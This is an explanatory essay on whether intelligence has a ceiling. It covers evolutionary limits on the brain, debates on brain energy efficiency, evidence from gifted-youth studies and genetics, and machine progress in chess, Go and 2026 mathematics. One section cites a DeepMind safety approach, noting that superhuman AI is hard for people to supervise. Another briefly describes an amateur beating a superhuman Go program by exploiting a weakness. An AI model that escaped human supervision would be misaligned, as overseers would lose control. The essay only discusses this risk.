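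Social conflict may have kept the human brain from growing further. Capuchin monkeys, which are clever and have complex societies, die more often from fights with other capuchins than from anything else. Overexploitation of food is another possible limit. On some islands in Thailand, macaques use stone tools to open shellfish so efficiently that they are depleting their own food supply. Arold also suggests that complex brains are more prone to mental illness, which affects about one person in four.

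This evidence is weak. Arold calls the capuchin example anecdotal, and many less intelligent animals also kill their own kind or exhaust their food. For the theory to hold, mental illness would have to reduce the number of children people had by more than intelligence raised it, and Arold doesn't show that it did. The theory is also mainly about why other species never reached our level of intelligence, so even if it is right, it does not show how far a brain could exceed that level.

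Dornhaus explains in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"* that natural selection does not favour endless increases in intelligence, because learning takes time and leads to mistakes. Some solitary bees in the American Southwest feed from a single species of cactus and recognise its flowers by instinct. A young bumblebee can learn to feed from almost any flower but may spend a long time working out what a flower is, so the solitary bees do better where cactus flowers are reliable.

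### When can people improve on what evolution produced?

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg test proposed human enhancements by asking, if the change would be so beneficial, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" Without a good answer, we should suspect a hidden drawback. In the updated version, Bostrom and colleagues accept three types of answer: conditions have changed, evolution could not have produced the improvement, or we want something other than what evolution selects for.

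Several of the constraints that limited brain size are weaker today. In rich countries another 400 kilocalories a day is cheap, a Caesarean can deliver a baby whose head is too large for the pelvis, and few children die before adulthood. Bostrom and colleagues therefore think that slightly more brain growth before birth or in infancy could be beneficial now, though it would have harmed hunter-gatherers. They are more cautious about drugs that reduce the need for sleep, because sleep does more than save energy and we don't understand its other functions well enough to know what we would lose.

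The best explanation for why more radical changes never occurred is that evolution could not produce them. Silicon chips could have been useful inside a skull, but no sequence of mutations was likely to build them. An existing design can also persist because every small change makes it worse.

Even if evolution had made the brain the best size for reproduction, a larger one might serve our other aims better. Natural selection stops enlarging the brain when another gram would harm reproduction as much as help it. That gram might still make a person better at mathematics, and someone who values mathematics more than having the largest possible family could reasonably want it.

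Costs such as food and childbirth don't set a ceiling on intelligence, because extra food and modern medicine would remove them. Ion-channel noise and slow signals would remain even with both.

But simply enlarging the brain would probably bring only modest gains. Bostrom and colleagues give a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and cognitive ability, and some later estimates are nearer 0.25. If this correlation were entirely causal, a brain one standard deviation larger than average would add about 4 to 6 IQ points.

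### Which of these limits apply to machines?

Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that human abilities are nowhere near a hard limit, because they depend on a brain with very specific constraints. It has about 100 billion neurons, which fire at most a few hundred times a second and send signals at no more than a few hundred metres a second. It also has limited memory, takes in and gives out information slowly, and has to fit inside a skull. A computer can fill a warehouse and use light to send signals about a million times faster than neurons can.

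Some of these constraints are peculiar to animals, while others are local versions of a problem that any machine would have:

| Constraint on the brain | Could we ease it in people? | Does it apply to computers? |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 watts of power | Yes, with more food | They also need power, but can use megawatts |
| Birth through the pelvis | Yes, with Caesareans | No |
| A long childhood | Partly, since it is now much safer | Training takes time, but engineers can copy the result |
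| Slow signals | Hardly | Delays remain, but signals can travel near the speed of light |
| Space for wiring | Hardly | Yes, though the machine can be much larger |
| Noise in ion channels | Not with neurons like ours | Other parts are noisy too, but their limits are different |

Noise is the clearest example of a problem that brains and computer chips share but that limits them differently. Scientific American warned in 2011 that transistors about 10 nanometres across would behave unpredictably, because the presence or absence of a single boron atom would affect them. Chipmakers largely avoided this by changing the transistor's shape so that its critical part needed few such atoms. Natural selection has no comparable way to replace the ion channel, which animals have relied on for more than half a billion years.

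The essay on organic lunches adds that much of what a brain does is unnecessary for a machine. Our neurons have to stay alive through changes in temperature, oxygen and nutrients, and our reasoning evolved partly for winning allies and mates. A machine's designer could devote those resources to other problems. A machine could therefore probably escape many of the brain's compromises, but listing them doesn't show how much smarter it would be.

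### Is the brain already close to the best possible computer?

Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* argues that the brain does about as well as any conventional learning machine could with 10 watts of power (Cannell's estimate), the brain's means of cooling and a human lifetime of experience. This contradicts the usual view that brains are inefficient. If Cannell is right, AI developers would have used up most possible hardware improvements by the time they matched the brain, which would make a sudden leap far beyond it less likely.

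Cannell's calculation starts from the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit. It treats a wire as a row of elements, each about a nanometre long, that each need at least a comparable amount of energy to pass a bit along. For all the brain's wiring, the minimum is between 0.1 and 1 watt, and the calculations at the synapses, where neurons meet, need about as much again. The brain uses roughly 10 watts, so by this estimate it is within a factor of about ten of the limit, or a little more.

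Cannell gives the same explanation for why neurons are slow. They fire at most about a thousand times a second, and energy use rises in proportion to speed. An equivalent machine running at a million cycles a second would therefore need 10 kilowatts, and one running at a billion would need 10 megawatts.

The weakest part of this argument is its estimate of the minimum energy for wires. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* objects that erasing information necessarily uses energy, but moving it need not. A hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using energy. Cannell replied that the estimate was meant only for conventional computers, which lose energy whenever they send a signal, and that hardly anyone is developing the alternatives. This narrows the claim considerably, and Cannell agreed to say "limits for conventional computation"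 in future.

An ordinary cable then turned out to beat the supposed minimum. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, which announces the winners of a contest for technical arguments about Cannell's claims, includes a calculation for 100 metres of coaxial cable. With one watt of signal power, the cable loses 0.906 watts as heat and can in theory carry 160 billion bits a second. The energy it loses per bit for each millimetre is

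0.906 / (160 billion × 100,000) joules ≈ 0.06 femtojoules

Cannell's minimum was about 10 femtojoules, more than 150 times as much. The example shows that this minimum is not a law of physics, although nobody could wire a brain or a chip with cable that thick. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it.

The argument from heat has a similar gap. Cannell calculates how hot a smaller or faster brain would get if it had to shed heat from its own surface, but a machine can pump the heat elsewhere. One reader of *Brain Efficiency* calculated that a cubic metre of water a second, warmed from 0 to 100 °C, would carry away about 400 megawatts, forty times the heat that Cannell's hypothetical brain running at a billion cycles a second would produce.

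Even if the brain is extremely energy-efficient, energy efficiency may be the wrong measure. Another reader compared brains to birds, which fly a long way on few calories but are much slower than jets. Cannell estimates that running a brain-sized model on 2021 hardware would take about a kilowatt, if anyone knew how to build one. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost less than $900 a year, so a machine could waste most of its energy and still be cheaper than an employee.

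Cannell also claims that the brain's circuits are close to the best possible, because people can recognise what they see in as little as a tenth of a second. Neurons take about 10 milliseconds per step, so they have time for only about ten steps. But the brain may use so few steps because its neurons are slow. One reader suggested that a method with 1,000 steps in sequence might need far less computation overall. Neurons would take ten seconds to run it, much too long for an animal that has to spot a predator, but a computer could do it in a tiny fraction of a second.

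Cannell does not conclude that AI will stop at the human level. The analysis excludes the methods people learn for discovering theories in physics or designing algorithms. Cannell thinks there is quite strong evidence that the brain is inefficient at multiplying large numbers, a task evolution never selected for.

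## What do differences between very able and exceptionally able people imply?

If the disadvantages of a bigger or busier brain had stopped human thinking from improving much further, the ablest people would all be close to the limit and nearly equal. A professor and a chess champion, for example, draw every game of noughts and crosses. If human intelligence in general is near its limit, we should expect something similar in mathematics and science, with exceptional people barely better than very able ones. We can call this the bunching test.

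The usual example of someone who doesn't fit is John von Neumann (1903–1957), who made fundamental contributions to mathematics, physics, game theory and the design of computers. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) collects his colleagues' impressions. Enrico Fermi told a former student that von Neumann thought faster than Fermi by as much as Fermi thought faster than the student. When Herman Goldstine, a computer pioneer, asked how *A Tale of Two Cities* began, von Neumann recited the first chapter until Goldstine stopped him ten or fifteen minutes later.

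Gaps between people should shrink as they approach a ceiling, but Fermi, a Nobel laureate, thought the second gap was as wide as the first. His comparison is only one man's impression, though, and it covers only speed. Eugene Wigner, another Nobel laureate, thought that von Neumann had a quicker mind than Einstein but that Einstein's understanding went deeper. Both remarks are anecdotes about a few famous people, which are weaker evidence than measurements of many people.

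### Why IQ scores can't settle it

Test scores may bunch together only because the test is too easy. In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) describe 563 children in the top 1% of ability who took difficult tests at about 13. Their scores varied widely, and the differences helped predict their careers. If they had taken the same tests at 17 or 18, the age the tests were designed for, nearly all of them would have scored close to the maximum.

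IQ scores have the opposite fault. They only rank people, and testers space the ranks along a bell curve, so the scores will have a long upper tail even if the people at the top are almost equal. If we scored a thousand sprinters this way, the fastest would get about 146 whether she won by a second or a hundredth of a second.

Hsu suggests that von Neumann might have been six standard deviations (SD) above average. On a bell curve, that is one person in a billion. There were about two billion people in the world when he was young, so the figure amounts to a guess that he was one of the two ablest people alive, and doesn't measure how far ahead of the third he was.

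The Finnish army's test shows how much such scores depend on where testers set the boundaries between marks. Each conscript gets a mark from 1 to 9, and the boundaries are meant to be half a standard deviation apart. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, reports that the boundaries stayed fixed for years while conscripts improved, raising the average mark to 5.87. The army then apparently changed the boundaries, and the average fell to 5.17 in one year, although conscripts had done better than ever on each part of the test.

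A bell curve also produces bunching, even without a ceiling. People with IQs above 130 average about 136, those above 145 average 149, and those above 160 average 163. The margin over the cut-off shrinks from nearly six points to just over three because very high scores are so rare. To test for bunching properly, we need to look at what people do outside IQ tests.

### What the ablest people go on to do

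The best evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which Lubinski and Benbow direct. It recruited American children who had taken the SAT, a university entrance exam, by age 13, and has followed more than 5,000 of them into adulthood. Lubinski and Benbow argue that earlier studies missed differences among very able people because the tests were too easy, the samples too small, the follow-up too short, or the achievements measured too common to separate good from outstanding.

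One analysis divided more than 2,300 participants in the top 1% of ability into quarters by SAT score. Over 25 years later, 13.2% of the top quarter had a patent, compared with 4.8% of the bottom quarter. In the top quarter, 10.5% had incomes in the top 5% nationally, compared with 4.8% in the bottom quarter.

Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013), in *Who Rises to the Top?*, looked at a much more select group, 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning. Lubinski and Benbow's review compares them with a similar group from a talent search at Duke University:

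| Group | Doctorate | At least one patent |
|---|---|---|
| American public | about 2% | about 1% |
| Top 1% | about 23% | 4.8% (lowest quarter) to 13.2% (highest) |
| Top 1 in 10,000, SMPY | 44% | 15% |
| Top 1 in 10,000, Duke | 37% | 9% |

Doctorates become much more common at each higher level of ability. The pattern for patents is less clear, since the Duke group had fewer patents than the top quarter of the top 1% did. This is partly because some people in the two most select groups qualified through their verbal scores and became lawyers or writers, who seldom invent things. In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006), 19% of those who qualified on mathematics had a patent by their mid-thirties.

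Lubinski and colleagues also compared 380 people whom a test at age 12 had placed in the top 1 in 10,000 with 586 graduate students at leading American departments of mathematics, engineering and physical science. About the same proportion of each group got permanent or potentially permanent posts at the country's top 50 universities. Among those who did, 21.7% of the first group were already full professors, compared with 6.5% of the former graduate students, even though the former graduate students were nearly two years older on average.

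All this counts against the threshold hypothesis, the popular idea that extra intelligence makes no further difference to achievement above some level, most often an IQ of 120 (Stewart-Williams, *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*). *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* rejects it because of differences within the top 1%. Wai and Brown (2021) review the evidence on creativity in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, and find that several of the studies supporting a threshold were small and that their estimates of where it is differ.

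Schooling is a more serious problem for SMPY. A reader of Stewart-Williams passes on Erik Hoel's objection that 95% of the most select group skipped grades or had their education accelerated in some other way. The study therefore shows what happens to very able children who also get special treatment. This weakens the comparison with the general public more than the comparisons within the top 1%, though the most able children may have had the most help there too. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* provides one check by comparing people with the same level of education, in a sample of 1,586 people in the top 1%. Whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, those with higher scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

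Opportunity also makes a large difference to what people achieve. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed contestants from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Those from low-income countries later published 34% fewer papers than equally talented contestants from rich countries. Some of the most able people in history probably never had the chance to show their ability, so the best achievements on record may understate what human brains can already do.

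The Olympiad also shows why it is hard to infer ability from achievements. According to an abstract of the research on Thingfinder (2019), a gold medallist is fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as someone with a PhD from a top-ten department. Yet each extra point at the Olympiad, out of 42, is associated with only 2.6% more publications later on, or about 29% more for ten extra points. Prizes exaggerate small differences, so the fiftyfold gap need not mean an enormous gap in talent. In the men's 100 metres final at the 2024 Olympics, for example, all eight runners finished within about 1% of the winning time, but only one got the gold medal.

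The outcome studies show that very able and exceptionally able people are not equal. To rule out a ceiling just above the best people, we would also need to know that the gaps at the top stay as wide as the gaps lower down, which these studies don't show.

### Do top earners show a plateau?

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) seems to have found the bunching that SMPY did not. It compared the ability scores of about 59,000 Swedish men with their later wages. According to Wash Park Prophet (2023), the scores came from a compulsory military test taken at 18 or 19, and the wages covered 11 years centred on the age of 40. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Linköping University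 (2023) adds that ability didn't explain differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and professors either.

This plateau, at one standard deviation above the mean, can't be a ceiling on human intelligence, because about one person in six scores higher. It reflects what high wages select for. The researchers attribute it to other causes, and the University of Amsterdam (2023) quotes their view that luck and social background probably matter a great deal.

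The Swedish test could hardly have detected bunching among exceptional people anyway. Like the Finnish test, it had only nine possible marks, and about 15% of the men got an 8 or a 9. With the standard boundaries, a 9 covers everyone with an IQ above about 126. Every participant in SMPY would have got the same mark, whether they were barely in the top 1% or in the top 1 in 10,000.

The plateau may also be peculiar to Sweden. Terviö repeated the analysis with Finnish data and got almost the same curve for the lower 90% of earners, but the average score rose faster within the top 10%. Among the highest-paid 1% of men, 29% had the top mark. A later paper by Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö found the same pattern in Finland and Norway, with over 350,000 men in each country. According to its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top 1% of earners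 scored a full standard deviation above median earners. Terviö considers several explanations for the discrepancy between Sweden and Finland, such as differences in how the two countries separate earnings from investment income or in how hard future top earners tried on the test, but calls it a mystery.

Even in Finland, wages are a poor measure of ability. The top 1% of earners there were, on average, only at the 80th percentile of the army's test. We can see why with a simple model in which ability and earnings both follow bell curves and have a correlation of r. People whose earnings are z standard deviations above average then have an average ability of

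r × z

The top 1% of earners have an average z-score of about 2.67 for earnings. If the correlation between earnings and ability is 0.4, their ability averages 1.07 standard deviations above the mean, even with no ceiling on ability. This model doesn't explain why the Swedish curve flattened, because it predicts that average ability keeps rising with earnings. To explain the flattening, luck or family would have to matter more at the top than lower down.

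Many able people also choose work that pays less than they could earn elsewhere. In Lubinski and colleagues' two groups, almost none of the former science graduate students earned $250,000 or more by their mid-thirties, but that doesn't mean they were less intelligent than people in finance. Inventing is more closely related to ability than income is. Terviö cites research on Finnish men in which about 7% of those with the highest score for visual and spatial reasoning were inventors, compared with under 1% of those below the median.

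### How far could existing genes go?

Hsu argues from genetics, rather than from comparisons of people's achievements, that people could be more intelligent than von Neumann. Intelligence is polygenic, which means that many gene variants each have a small effect on it. Nobody has all the favourable variants, so we can ask how intelligent a person with all of them would be.

Suppose that n variants matter, that each has a better and a worse version which are equally common, and that every copy of a better version adds the same amount. People carry two copies of each gene, so they have 2n copies in all, of which n are the better version on average. Getting a better or worse copy is like tossing a coin, so the standard deviation is √(2n × ½ × ½), or √(n/2). A person with nothing but better versions would have n more of them than average, and so would be

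n / √(n/2) = √(2n)

standard deviations above the mean. Hsu's rough estimate of n is 10,000, which gives 141. (Hsu's own calculation leaves out how common the variants are and gets √n, or 100.)

In this model, von Neumann, at +6 SD, would have had about 10,424 of the 20,000 better copies (52%), while the average person has 10,000 (50%). The chance of getting all 20,000 by ordinary reproduction is about one in 10^6,020, so the absence of any such person in history is not evidence about whether one is possible.

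Taken literally, though, 141 standard deviations is absurd. Hsu estimates that about as many variants affect height, which has a standard deviation of around 7 centimetres. The same calculation for height would give a person nearly ten metres taller than average, whose bones could not support their weight. The calculation must fail well before that point, for one or more of several possible reasons.

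The simplest is the assumption that both versions are equally common. Hsu's data suggest that the worse versions are mostly rare, as we would expect if natural selection had been removing them. If each has a frequency of p, the best combination is only

√(2np / (1 − p))

standard deviations above the mean. With 10,000 variants, this is 47 if p is 10%, and 14 if p is 1%. Hsu's estimate of n is also shaky, because it comes from a few thousand people in whom the signal was weaker than the statistical noise. The square root makes this less of a problem than it sounds, since even 1,000 equally common variants would allow 45 standard deviations. And these are standard deviations of the genetic part of intelligence. If genes account for half of the variation in test scores, each one is worth only about 0.7 of an ordinary standard deviation.

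The assumption that effects add up is harder to check. It works well enough within the normal range, and breeders of dairy cattle rely on it. Hsu explains why it would work there even if genes interact in complicated ways. When two variants each have a frequency of 10%, they turn up together only about 1% of the time, so their interaction has little influence on the differences between people. But this also means that the differences between people tell us little about such interactions, or about what would happen to somebody far outside the usual range. Suppose that a genetic score of x standard deviations really produced an ability of

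20 × (1 − e^(−x/20))

At x = 3 this gives 2.8, which would be hard to distinguish from 3 in real data. At x = 141 it gives 20.

Variants can also have side effects, so the complete set might do more harm than good. Fruit flies bred to learn better, for example, live shorter lives. As Hsu points out, wild hens lay about one egg a month, while modern farm hens have been bred to lay almost one a day, which probably no wild hen ever did. But making so many eggshells uses a lot of calcium, and laying hens often have weak bones.

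Finally, nobody knows what 141 standard deviations of intelligence would mean. That would be an IQ of about 2,200, but IQ scores come from ranking existing people.

Hsu makes a more modest claim than the calculation, that the right combination of existing variants could produce somebody as far beyond von Neumann as he was beyond an ordinary person, or about +12 SD. If the worse versions typically have a frequency of about 10%, that level would be well within the possible range even if interactions and side effects removed most of the 47 standard deviations. If the frequency is nearer 1%, the possible gain may fall slightly short. Breeding results support Hsu's claim. Hsu quotes the geneticist James Crow's figure for the gap between the high-oil and low-oil strains of maize, which is 32 standard deviations of the original population. Most of that gap must be on the high side, because the low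 strain's oil content could not fall below zero.

### When would a ceiling cause bunching?

Hsu's rare harmful variants also show a limitation of the bunching test. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* points out that harmful mutations would make people differ in intelligence whether or not the human brain could be improved. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean adding a part would make it better. Perhaps everyone has the same basic design but different numbers of faults, and a genome with no faults is the ceiling.

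Suppose the average person has m such faults, all equally harmful and distributed at random. The standard deviation is then √m faults, so a person with none would be √m standard deviations above average. If m were 9, the ceiling would be at +3 SD, or an IQ of 145. One person in 8,100 would have no faults, so about a million people alive today would be tied for the highest ability. We don't see anything like this. If m were 1,000, the ceiling would be 32 standard deviations above average. Nobody would ever come close to it, and the distribution of ability would look like an ordinary bell curve.

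The lack of bunching is therefore good evidence against a ceiling that some living people have already reached, but little evidence for or against a higher one. On either account, the most able people so far are well short of the best that human genes could produce. This is relevant to the ceiling for brains made of neurons, but not for machines.

### Are the village idiot and Einstein close together?

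Yudkowsky thinks people have a misleading picture of how much human intelligence varies. In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* (Read the Sequences), he describes a diagram he used in lectures. It shows a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end of a long scale of intelligence, with the last two almost touching. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw it in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be far to the right.

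Yudkowsky compares the design of people's brains. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so whatever makes Einstein better at physics must be a fairly small adjustment. If small adjustments can make that much difference, a thoroughly redesigned brain might surpass Einstein's by much more than his surpasses the village idiot's.

AI Impacts measures performance instead and concludes that the human range is wide, at least compared with the range below it. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the most productive researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and one scored 100. Chess programs took about forty years to go from the level of a mediocre player to that of a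 world champion. Such a wide range can also support the view that there is room above us, because it would be a surprising coincidence if performance kept improving across it and then stopped exactly at the level of the best living person. But AI Impacts doesn't draw that conclusion, and says it isn't addressing how far above humans intelligence could go.

The two pictures are mostly compatible, because brains can be similar in design and still perform very differently. Shockley's own explanation for the differences in output shows how. A successful paper requires several things to go well, such as choosing a good problem, solving it, and writing up the result. If there are eight of these and one researcher is a third better than another at each, the advantages multiply to

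(4/3)^8 ≈ 10

and one publishes ten times as much as the other. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay, bob unwin9, suggests another way to reconcile them. Einstein and the village idiot both learned a language without lessons, understood other people's motives and recognised objects at a glance. They differed in slow, deliberate reasoning. Hofstadter's picture is about right if we are only interested in physics, and Yudkowsky's is about right if we count everything that a brain does.

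Even if tiny changes to the brain's design cause huge changes in performance, it doesn't follow that a few more would take us far past Einstein, because tiny changes that do damage can also have huge effects. AI Impacts notes that a brain-dead person's brain often has much the same architecture as a healthy one, and nobody would infer that the first is easy to turn into the second. If Einstein mainly had fewer faults than other people, the gap between him and the village idiot shows how much harm small faults can do, but is only weak evidence of how much good an improvement would do.

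The two pictures do conflict over how quickly AI should pass through the human range. If that range is a tiny part of the space of possible designs, a machine might go from the village idiot's level to Einstein's almost at once. AI Impacts cites as evidence against such a narrow range the fact that programs took decades to cross it in chess, Go and draughts, but it warns that general intelligence may behave differently and that human variation is weak evidence about the likely pace of AI.

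Yudkowsky gives another reason, independent of the diagram, for thinking that Einstein was far from the limit. If an important insight takes five minutes, someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has time for 5,760 of them a month, far more than any scientist has had. Most insights need weeks of preparation and many need the results of an experiment, so the figure is not a realistic target. But a mind that could work all day as well as Einstein did in his best hours would achieve far more than he did, even if it never had a thought that was beyond him.

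## What happened when machines reached human level?

If human intelligence were close to the limit for any physical machine, a program's progress at a task should slow as it approached the level of the best people and stop just above it. Programs have now reached that level at several tasks, so we can check whether this happened.

### The "no human ceiling" assumption

Google DeepMind's plans for AI safety depend on the assumption that AI will keep improving at a task after it matches the most capable human. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this the "no human ceiling" assumption. It matters for safety because people find it hard to supervise a system that is better than they are.

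Shah and colleagues begin with tasks at which machines already outperform everyone, such as chess, Go, and predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape. Because these tasks are narrow, they add that AI has become more general. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. OpenAI's o1, a general language model from 2024, ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and was more accurate than people with PhDs on a set of graduate-level science problems. If general systems keep improving, they should surpass people at more and more tasks. Shah and colleagues also looked for a principled argument that AI would stop at the level of the best humans, and found none.

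That last claim is the weakest, because failing to find an argument is weak evidence unless the search was thorough, and they admit that their evidence is somewhat anecdotal. But they point out that superhuman programs often work very differently from people, so the programs may not share human limits. The biology supports this, since a computer isn't limited by the size of the birth canal or by the roughly 20 watts that a brain runs on.

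### Chess and Go

In 2024 the best chess program had an Elo rating of 3643. The highest rating any person had reached was 2882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. If a player is rated *d* points above an opponent, the player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

With a gap of 761 points, this comes to 98.8%. Here are some other ratings on the same basis:

| Player | Rating | Expected score against Carlsen at his peak |
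|---|---|---|
| Human beginner | about 800 | 0.0006% |
| Top chess computer of 1984 | 1631 | 0.07% |
| Kasparov at his peak | 2851 | 46% |
| Best program of 2024 | 3643 | 98.8% |

Chess programs get their ratings mostly by playing each other, so their ratings are only roughly comparable with people's. If the ratings are taken at face value, the best program was as far above Carlsen as Carlsen was above a strong club player.

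According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), chess programs played at a beginner's level almost as soon as they could play, then took about 49 years to become superhuman. They were still improving about 11 years later.

Chess programs kept improving after they passed the best humans, though their progress may have slowed somewhat. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* follows the yearly winners on a Swedish list of chess computers, from the machine rated 1631 in 1984 to a program that surpassed human players on an ordinary PC by 2005. If we take Kasparov's peak as the human level, the programs gained about 58 points a year over that period. From there to the best program of 2024, they gained about 42 points a year, although the ratings come from different lists. A ceiling at human level would have stopped them near 2900, and they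 gained more than 700 points beyond that. Some slowing would be natural even without such a ceiling, because chess has a perfect strategy and strong programs increasingly draw with each other as they approach it.

Go shows even less sign of a barrier. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) reports that programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, which they reached in 2017. DeepMind rated its program AlphaGo at 3,144 when it beat the European champion in October 2015 and at 3,739 when it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. A new version had reached 4,858 by January 2017. AlphaGo therefore gained about 120 points a month on the way to the top of the human range and about 110 a month after passing it. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, reached 5,185, roughly 1,500 points above the best professionals, which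 corresponds to an expected score of more than 99.9% against them.

These scores come from ordinary games. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, by luring it into a kind of position it misjudged. Another program had found the weakness, but Pelrine had learned to exploit it himself and had no help during the games. A machine can be far better than people on average and still make mistakes that a decent amateur would not.

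### Can a machine that imitates people surpass them?

Go programs can learn by playing, but language models, the systems behind chatbots, start by learning to predict text that people wrote. This gives perhaps the best principled argument for a ceiling at human level. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and its penalty is larger the less likely it considered the word that actually came next. The average penalty is

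−Σ *p*(*x*) log *q*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is how often people write *x*, and *q*(*x*) is the probability the model assigns to *x*. The penalty is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the ideal model writes exactly as people do, mistakes included. Suppose 70% of people answer a question correctly and the other 30% give the same wrong answer. A model that matches these proportions has an average penalty of 0.61 (using natural logarithms). A model that assigns 99% to the right answer and 1% to the wrong one has an average penalty of 1.39, so training it to reduce the penalty would make it less accurate.

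Even a model that only imitates people could surpass them in some ways. A model that could imitate every specialist would know more than any one of them. Some text is also harder to predict than to write. A chemist can read the result of an experiment off an instrument, but a model that predicts the result in advance has to know some chemistry. We can also ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer. If each answer has a 60% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the majority of 101 answers will be right about 98% of the time. In practice the errors are rarely independent, and voting lowers accuracy on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong.

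Developers get past the limit more directly by training models on outcomes that a computer can check. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program runs the code, compares the answer or verifies the proof. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely, whether or not they resemble what a person would do. If the model finds a certain kind of proof once in a thousand attempts on average, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and training on that success makes the next one easier to find. After many rounds, the model may find such proofs routinely and begin to solve, about once in a thousand attempts, problems that used to be out of reach.

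DeepMind moved beyond learning from human examples in Go before anyone did so with chatbots. According to Shah and colleagues, the first AlphaGo trained on human games, while later versions surpassed people by playing only against themselves.

The method needs some attempts to succeed and a way to tell which ones did, so it should work best in subjects with reliable tests. Yudkowsky, as quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), expects the method to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Mathematics has a reliable test, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a sufficiently exact language.

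### The mathematics of 2026

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, level with the best school pupils in the world. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, and the locations of those zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

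The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which certified that the proof is correct. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several proof checkers had accepted the proof.

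Few people expected a proof so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The problem was one of the Millennium Prize problems, and skilled forecasters had given only a 10% chance that any more of them would be solved by the end of the year.

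A single famous proof could be a fluke, so counts of many problems are more informative. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record was four in a year, so the recent annual rate is about 16 times that record.

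Much of the wave came from OpenAI, which released results on 372 open problems at once in October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of these are complete solutions and another 27% settle special cases. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, so the complete solutions cover roughly 6% of the total. Within days of the release, the company had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14.

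The data don't support the idea that AI has been selectively solving problems that happen to suit computers, such as those that a single counterexample can settle. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's release was 21%. The Riemann hypothesis is also evidence against this idea, because people had been naming it for decades as the problem that would show how powerful AI had become.

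In this subject, machines kept improving after they caught up with the best people. It is less clear that they have passed what human brains could do. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), readers using AI models reported problems in Masullo's draft within hours. If he manages to repair it, then a human brain was capable of finding a proof, and the machine only found one sooner.

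### What machines still do worse

Mathematics also involves more than finding proofs. Alpöge's attempt to write out the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 34 years to read at twenty pages a day. The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł, quoted in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), objects that mathematics is really about the question "why?", which the proof doesn't answer. Anyone who judges mathematicians by how well they explain things could still rank people first.

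Outside mathematics and programming, the record is much more mixed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, notes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". Patel thinks current AI is worse than people at almost everything, including learning an unfamiliar video game quickly, and has reached or passed human level mainly in fields with plenty of checkable results. A video editor has to learn what a particular client likes, and no program can check that the way a proof checker checks a proof.

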